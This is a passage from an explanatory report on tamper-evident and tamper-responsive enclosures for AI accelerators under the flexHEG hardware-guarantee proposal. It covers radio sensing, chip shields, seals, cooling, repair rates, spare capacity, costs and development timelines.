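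The newer experiment addressed a different attack, in which someone with an exact copy of the computer learns how a needle changes the signal, then transmits a second signal that cancels the change. To prevent this, the team put a panel of 64 small reflectors inside the case. Each can reflect a wave either unchanged or inverted, so the panel has 2<sup>64</sup> settings. An intruder who does not know the current setting cannot work out the right cancelling signal. In simulated attacks, the share of needles that went undetected fell below 10% at the frequencies where the panel had the most effect.

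The panel also helped with fans, which were a serious problem. The team compared random panel settings with one tuned to reduce the fan's influence, using a narrow band of frequencies and a 0.3 mm needle 20 mm inside the case.

| Panel setting | When the threshold was set | False alarms, fan running | Needles missed, fan running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | fan off | 83% | 7% |
| Random | fan on | 0% | 77% |
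| Tuned | fan off | 2.4% | 20% |
| Tuned | fan on | 0% | 23% |

Tuning made the system far more useful, but these figures still fall far short of what self-disablement would require. The percentages are shares of individual readings, so at one reading a second, a 2.4% rate would produce a false alarm about every 42 seconds. The false-alarm rates of zero are less reassuring than they look, because Shaygan Tabar and colleagues set the threshold at the highest reading they had seen from the untouched computer, which rules out false alarms in that set of readings by definition. At one reading a second, a server would take more than 31 million readings a year. Before trusting the system to trigger a mechanism that destroys accelerators, an owner would want evidence from about a year of readings on many machines.

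The system was also slow. The laboratory instrument in the 2022 experiment took about 250 milliseconds per reading and the cheap radios about 700, and the system then averaged ten readings, though Staat and colleagues had not tried to make either device fast. The system also needs a battery and must treat any loss of power as an intrusion.

Unlike a mesh or a PUF cover, radio sensing lets technicians open the case, make a repair, close it and record a new reference. For flexHEG, the other parties would have to control the recording of new references. Otherwise, the owner could open the case, alter the hardware and record the altered state as normal. An operator could also add radio sensing to servers already in use. *When the hardware traps criminals*, an article from CASA, the German research cluster behind the 2022 experiment, reports that a company already uses the technology to protect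 parts of critical infrastructure.

Radio readings could in principle also supply a key. *Enclosure-PUF*, an earlier talk at the Chaos Communication Congress, proposed protecting a computer's secrets this way, without any circuit to detect attacks or delete data. Staat and colleagues note that the demonstration did not include results from repeatable attacks, and that it is not simple to show how much unpredictability the readings contain.

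### Shields on the chip itself

An intruder who gets past the case still has to reach the wiring in the chip. Petrie and Aarne expect this to require advanced equipment such as a focused ion beam. A larger enclosure around the chip would make it harder to bring that equipment close. A chip-level barrier can also be added early in the supply chain, before anyone can divert unprotected parts.

Such a barrier has to cover both faces of the chip. Clemens Helfmeier's team got around a chip's tamper detection by probing the chip from the back, according to Staat and colleagues. An older design by Pim Tuyls and colleagues put a randomised coating over the top of a chip and derived a key from the coating's electrical properties. Immler and colleagues object that this design does not address attacks on a running chip and leaves the circuit board exposed.

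AMD's tamper-resistant Versal devices, from November 2026, have a second die with sensors bonded over the back of the main one. If someone disturbs the second die, the chip will not start. Versal devices are adaptive chips, whose circuits customers can reconfigure after manufacture, not data-centre AI accelerators. Still, the response is close to what treaty enforcement needs, because it leaves an intruder with a chip that does not run and uses no explosive or surge of current that could go wrong. The open question for flexHEG is whether a state with many chips to practise on could remove the sensor die and imitate its signals.

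Petrie's embedded off-switches would spread the protection throughout the accelerator's circuits, while a sensor die puts it in one layer. A single layer is easier to add to an existing design but may be easier to bypass. Neither approach could be added to accelerators already in service. An accelerator loses much of its heat through the back of the die, so a sensor layer there would have to conduct heat well.

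A barrier around the main die alone leaves the accelerator's memory outside, and the chip would have to encrypt everything it sends there. Petrie and Aarne estimate the cost for an Nvidia H100, which exchanges about 3 × 10<sup>12</sup> bytes a second with its memory. At roughly 75 operations per byte, and with 1.98 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second available, encryption would take

(3 × 10<sup>12</sup> × 75) / (1.98 × 10<sup>15</sup>) ≈ 11%

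of the chip's computing power. Encrypting only the links to neighbouring GPUs would take about 3%. Dedicated encryption circuits might bring both figures down, but 11% is well above the 1–2% rise in cost that Petrie and Aarne regard as a rough limit in typical cases.

### Seals and cameras

Nuclear inspectors cannot watch every container all year, so they seal each one, point a camera at it and come back later. Because the seal is there to reveal tampering rather than prevent it, it only has to be hard to open and close again, or to replace with a copy, without leaving a sign that the inspector can recognise. Petrie and Aarne think these methods would be fairly simple to adapt to AI chips, and data centres typically have cameras already.

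Seals have a poor record. Roger Johnston and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States tested a wide range of seals and found that they could defeat them, often quickly and with simple tools. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that some Cold War seals can apparently be broken, but they argue that an intruder would probably struggle to break the seals on a large fraction of a data centre's accelerators without being noticed, and that several kinds of protection could be layered.

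Whether numbers help depends on how good the forgeries are. Suppose an owner opens a share f of the seals, an inspector examines m seals at random, and the inspector recognises an opened seal with probability q. The chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − fq)<sup>m</sup>.

If the owner has opened 10% of the seals and the inspector examines 600, even a 5% chance of recognising each opened seal gives a 95% chance of discovery. If the chance of recognising each one is 0.1%, the chance of discovery falls to 6%. If the owner can reseal perfectly, it is zero, however many accelerators they have opened. Petrie and Aarne's argument therefore holds for seals that usually show some trace of being defeated, but not for a seal with a flaw that lets the owner defeat it without a trace. Using several unrelated types of seal would reduce the risk of one flaw defeating them all.

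The labour required is a better argument for their view. If it takes half an hour to open and reseal one accelerator, 10,000 of them take 5,000 hours, or about a month for 20 people working eight-hour days. That would be difficult to hide from cameras and from every employee who might talk. But the argument weakens as the security boundary grows. Nvidia's NVL72 rack holds 72 accelerators, so 139 rack-level seals would cover the same 10,000 chips. At half an hour each, the owner could open and reseal those racks in about 70 hours, although altering the hardware inside would take longer.

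An inspector abroad can trust a camera's video only if the camera signs it with a key that the owner cannot extract, because the owner controls the building, the power and the network. The camera therefore needs a secure enclosure too. It would be far easier to enclose than an accelerator, since it is small and cheap and gives off little heat.

Radio sensing might eventually let inspectors check an enclosure from a distance. Shaygan Tabar and colleagues suggest that an inspector could send random settings for the reflecting panel and compare the resulting radio readings with ones recorded when the case was intact. To avoid detection, an owner who had altered the inside would have to predict the right reading for each setting. They leave to future work whether the readings are hard enough to predict. According to CASA, its researchers proposed a similar technique some years ago for monitoring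 nuclear disarmament.

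## Enclosing an AI server: heat, repairs, cost and time

Nvidia's NVL72 is a liquid-cooled rack of 72 Blackwell accelerators. Petrie and Aarne cite a prediction by the research firm SemiAnalysis that it would be a major part of the data-centre construction under way in 2025. It has 18 compute trays, each with four accelerators, two ordinary processors and four network cards. Nine switches connect all the accelerators to one another over NVLink, Nvidia's fast interconnect, and optical cables run from the network cards to the rest of the data centre. The security boundary of a flexHEG enclosure could surround each chip, each tray or the whole rack.

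### Chip, tray or rack

The rack would be the easiest to enclose. Its enclosure would not have to fit closely around a particular circuit board, and the NVL72 follows a published rack standard, so one design might suit several products. The NVLink cables would all stay inside. Only the traffic to the wider network, up to 128 gigabytes per second for each H100, would need encryption. By Petrie and Aarne's method, that would take

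(128 × 10<sup>9</sup> × 75) / (1.98 × 10<sup>15</sup>) ≈ 0.5%

of the chip's computing power. A boundary around each tray would leave the NVLink cables exposed, and encrypting those takes about 3%. It would also leave the switches outside. Some switches do arithmetic on the data passing through them, which they could not do with encrypted data unless they held keys and had protection of their own.

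An intruder who opens a rack enclosure once reaches 72 accelerators. The rack also has a much larger surface to monitor. At 0.6 by 1.1 by 2.2 metres, its surface is about 9 square metres, roughly 450 times the area of a PUF cover that Immler's team tested. A chip-level boundary is small and hard to attack without specialised tools, but it needs the chipmaker's help and years of preparation. A tray enclosure falls between the two, exposing four accelerators per opening, and a third party could design one without changing the chips.

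### Getting the heat out

If the boundary runs between a chip and its cooler, all of the chip's heat has to pass through it. For a flat layer, the temperature difference between the two faces is

ΔT = PL / (Ak),

where P is the power, L the thickness of the layer, A its area and k the thermal conductivity of the material. In the interim report, Petrie and colleagues work through the case of a 700-watt die of 820 square millimetres under 2 cm of solid copper, which has a conductivity of 401 watts per metre per kelvin:

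ΔT = (700 × 0.02) / (0.00082 × 401) ≈ 42 °C.

If the outer face stayed at 20 °C, the die would reach about 62 °C, which is hot but workable. The trouble is that tamper-sensing meshes usually sit in plastic, and a typical polymer conducts heat about 2,000 times worse than copper. For a layer only 0.1 mm thick with a conductivity of 0.2,

ΔT = (700 × 0.0001) / (0.00082 × 0.2) ≈ 427 °C.

Both results ignore heat that spreads sideways, so they overstate the difference, especially for the thick copper. But even if a metal lid first spread the heat over four times the area, the polymer would still add about 107 °C. Directly over the bare die, it would have to be about 0.002 mm thick to add only 10 °C. An ordinary polymer mesh therefore cannot go between the chip and the cooler, but a silicon sensor layer, like the second die on AMD's Versal chips, might work. Silicon has a thermal conductivity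 of around 150 W/m·K, so 0.1 mm of it would add less than 1 °C, plus whatever the bonding material adds.

The alternative is to put the cooler inside the boundary and let air or liquid carry the heat out. At the B200's 1,200 watts, the four accelerators in a tray produce 4.8 kilowatts of heat. Removing it takes about 0.11 litres of water per second or 400 litres of air per second, if the coolant warms by 10 °C on its way through. Liquid cooling therefore needs only narrow pipes through the wall, while air cooling needs large openings.

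Petrie and Aarne suggest two ways to cool the enclosed chips with liquid. The simpler is to run the data centre's pipes through the wall and fit them with a barrier that lets liquid through but stops tools. The other is a closed loop. Coolant stays inside the enclosure and passes its heat to a second stream of liquid through a heat exchanger in the wall. This leaves no open channel to the chips, but the extra heat transfer requires a temperature difference, so the chips would run somewhat hotter. The loop would probably also need a pump inside the enclosure, where technicians could not easily reach it.

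For air-cooled servers, Petrie and colleagues propose walls of compressed, metal-coated foam. Air could pass through under high pressure, but a probe would have no straight path, and a radio sensor would check for changes in the foam's shape. They give no test results for this design. They think engineers can probably adapt existing enclosures to the heat of an accelerator, but say that specific designs still need thermal calculations.

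### Repairs

Training large models involves frequent hardware faults. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's run on about 16,000 H100s had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, and confirmed or suspected hardware problems caused about 78% of them. The yearly rate per accelerator was therefore about

(419 × 0.78 / 16,000) × (365 / 54) ≈ 0.14.

Meta has since published figures that imply two different rates of hardware interruption. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day in a job on about 32,000 GPUs, again with 78% related to hardware. If each server has eight GPUs, that is about 0.08 hardware interruptions per GPU per year. The paper also estimates that a job on 100,000 GPUs has a failure every 18 minutes, which gives about 0.23 hardware interruptions per GPU per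 year if hardware causes the same share.

| Boundary | Accelerators inside | Peak heat from accelerators | Hardware interruptions per year, at the Llama 3 rate | Range from the 2026 figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | 1 | 1.2 kW | 0.14 | 0.08–0.23 |
| Tray | 4 | 4.8 kW | 0.55 | 0.3–0.9 |
| Rack | 72 | 86 kW | 10 | 6–16 |

Many of these faults would not require anyone to open an enclosure. Salpekar and colleagues found that rebooting usually cleared faults in the operating system's core. They also traced 37 cases of corrupted or invalid numbers to seven servers, so one bad machine can cause many interruptions. They did this partly with software that repeats the same training steps and compares the results, which would also work on a sealed server. During the 54 days of the Llama 3 run, Meta's engineers had to intervene significantly by hand only three times to keep the training job going,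 but technicians may have repaired many more machines afterwards.

Neither paper reports how many faults needed a technician to open the server. If one in five did, each rack would need two openings a year, and a data centre with 10,000 accelerators in 139 racks would need about 280. Smaller enclosures would not make the hardware more reliable, so the total would be similar, but each opening would expose one or four accelerators instead of 72. Petrie and colleagues note that with one accelerator per enclosure, operators could swap out a faulty unit as they do now.

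Some failures occur in less expensive parts. In Salpekar and colleagues' list, storage drives account for 4.4% of interruptions, and network switches and cables for 5.3%. A designer could keep drives outside the boundary and encrypt the data on them, so that a failed drive would not leave several working accelerators unusable.

Frequent openings may be acceptable for a tamper-evident enclosure if the other parties can supervise them. Petrie and Aarne want the first development project to study how often data-centre hardware needs maintenance and to write procedures that prevent an owner from passing off tampering as a repair. They would prefer that nobody open a tamper-responsive enclosure once the maker has closed it.

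### Spare capacity and false trips

One way to avoid repairs is to seal in more accelerators than the owner needs. Solid-state drives already work like this, with spare memory that replaces worn-out regions. The developers of the K2 language model kept four backup servers for 60 working ones and had hardware problems almost every week, according to *LLM360 K2* (2025). They could remove and repair a failed server, but in a sealed rack each spare used is gone permanently.

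If, as before, one in five hardware interruptions is permanent, and each permanent one disables one accelerator, a sealed NVL72 would lose an average of eight accelerators in four years. If failures were independent, the owner would have to keep 13 of the 72 in reserve for at least a 95% chance of never running short. This would raise the hardware cost of each of the other 59 by 22%. If only one interruption in 20 were permanent, five spares would be enough, raising the cost by about 7%. The real cost could be lower if the owner can use the spares until others fail, or higher if a single fault disables a whole tray.

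The network layout affects whether spares work. In the NVL72, every accelerator connects to central switches, so losing one leaves the paths between the others intact. Google connects its accelerators, called TPUs, in a grid, where Petrie and Aarne expect a dead one to cause real routing problems. Software can also limit the disruption from failures. Salpekar and colleagues divide a training job into groups of thousands of GPUs, so that a failure stops only one group. They estimate that with about 100,000 GPUs, this raises the share of time spent on useful training from 44% to 80%.

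Owners could also lose working accelerators to false trips. The interim report gives no target rate for these, but says that designers should make the rate a priority and test it thoroughly. If each enclosure had a one in 400 chance of a false trip per year, and each trip destroyed everything inside, an owner would lose about 1% of the accelerators over four years. This share is the same for any size of enclosure, but a false trip in a rack enclosure would destroy 72 accelerators at once. Demonstrating such a low rate would be expensive. Even if no false trip occurred, testers would need about 1,200 enclosure-years of operation to be 95% confident that the annual rate was below one in 400. For rack enclosures, that means running 1,200 racks, containing more than 86,000 accelerators, for a year.

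AI data centres are also a difficult place for sensitive alarms. During the Llama 3 run, tens of thousands of GPUs sometimes started or stopped work together, which instantly changed the site's power use by tens of megawatts. Midday heat changed training speed by 1–2%. Voltage and temperature sensors would have to withstand such changes without triggering, and one electrical disturbance could trip many enclosures at once. This would do far less damage if the enclosures only erased their keys, or paused first as IBM's cards do.

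### Cost

None of the flexHEG documents gives a price for an enclosure. Petrie and colleagues see no major reason to expect a high cost per unit, but say it depends on the design. Their proof of concept was to cost less than $5,000 per unit, most of it for the AI processor, but it did not have to be fully secure, so that figure is a poor guide to the price of an enclosure.

Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that AI developers would accept an extra cost of 1–2% in typical cases, 5% if regulations require it, and 20% if there is strong support from senior leaders. For an accelerator with a hypothetical price of $30,000, these limits are $300–600, $1,500 and $6,000. These amounts would have to cover all of flexHEG, including the guarantee processor and any encryption hardware as well as the enclosure.

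Spare capacity and encryption could use up these allowances even without the cost of the enclosure. If an enclosure makes repairs impossible, the spares needed could make it expensive even if the enclosure itself is cheap. Five spares in a sealed rack would exceed the 5% limit, and thirteen would exceed the 20% limit. A tray boundary that used 3% of the accelerators' computing power for encryption would exceed the typical limit, unless dedicated circuits reduced the burden.

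### Development and deployment

Petrie and Aarne estimate that adapting existing tamper-evident methods to data-centre accelerators would take 2–10 person-years of work, and that operators could use the result within one to three years. The project would recommend a specific design and, ideally, have outside experts try to break it. Advancing hardware security would take longer, and they give no estimate for a tamper-responsive enclosure that could withstand attacks by a state.

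The enclosure is a small part of the flexHEG plan. The estimates for the enclosure, the guarantee processor, the tracking of computations and the automatic checking of rules add up to roughly 40–90 person-years, not counting the work of combining the parts. The estimated budget for the whole effort is $10–100 million. If the parts were easy to integrate with current hardware, deployment could follow in two to four years, through retrofits or firmware updates.

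Building flexHEG into the accelerators themselves would take longer. Petrie and Aarne guess that manufacturers would need one to four years to add the changes to all leading designs. They also estimate, from the research group Epoch AI's data on Nvidia's sales, that a chip generation stops mattering for frontier development 2.7–3.9 years after its successor is launched. Unmodified chips would therefore stop mattering 3.7–7.9 years after the manufacturer starts work, or between mid-2030 and late 2034 if work started in December 2026. It would take longer if the growth in computing power slows, because old chips would keep their importance.

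Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG ready for large-scale deployment by 2027, because companies planned enormous data centres for 2025–2030 and might keep using the same hardware afterwards. By their estimates, integrated hardware could not meet that date, but a tamper-evident retrofit could have if a well-funded team had started promptly in 2025.

### Funding and prototypes

The August 2024 memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, was more optimistic, predicting that a coordinated effort could produce "compelling prototypes" by the end of 2025. The goal was to bring every component to at least level 7 on the standard technology readiness scale, which requires showing that a prototype works in its intended setting.

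The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) lists about $4.1 million in expected funding from Jaan Tallinn, the Future of Life Institute and Blake Borgeson. This is less than half the lowest budget that Petrie and Aarne later proposed. The largest recommended grant was $1.229 million for Amodo Design. A "Security Layers" project at the company Earendil was to receive $778,000, and TamperSec $461,000. The fund describes the grants as general support, so the amounts do not show how much went into enclosures.

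TamperSec's work is the most clearly relevant. According to a job notice on jonathan h's LessWrong page, the company develops secure physical enclosures for AI hardware. The job is for an engineer to design and prototype sensor layers and conductive traces. The product is said to prevent even nanometre-scale changes to a chip, but the notice includes no test results.

Other prototypes cover different parts of flexHEG. Petrie and Aarne mention one that measures an accelerator's power use in fine detail to help check what it is computing, which is a job for the guarantee processor. A 2025 talk at BSides Las Vegas, a security conference, described tests of a way to destroy a GPU when a tamper sensor goes off. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of an accelerator running at full power inside a flexHEG enclosure. The memo's deadline therefore seems to have passed without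 a public prototype of the enclosure, and large-scale deployment in 2027 looks very unlikely.
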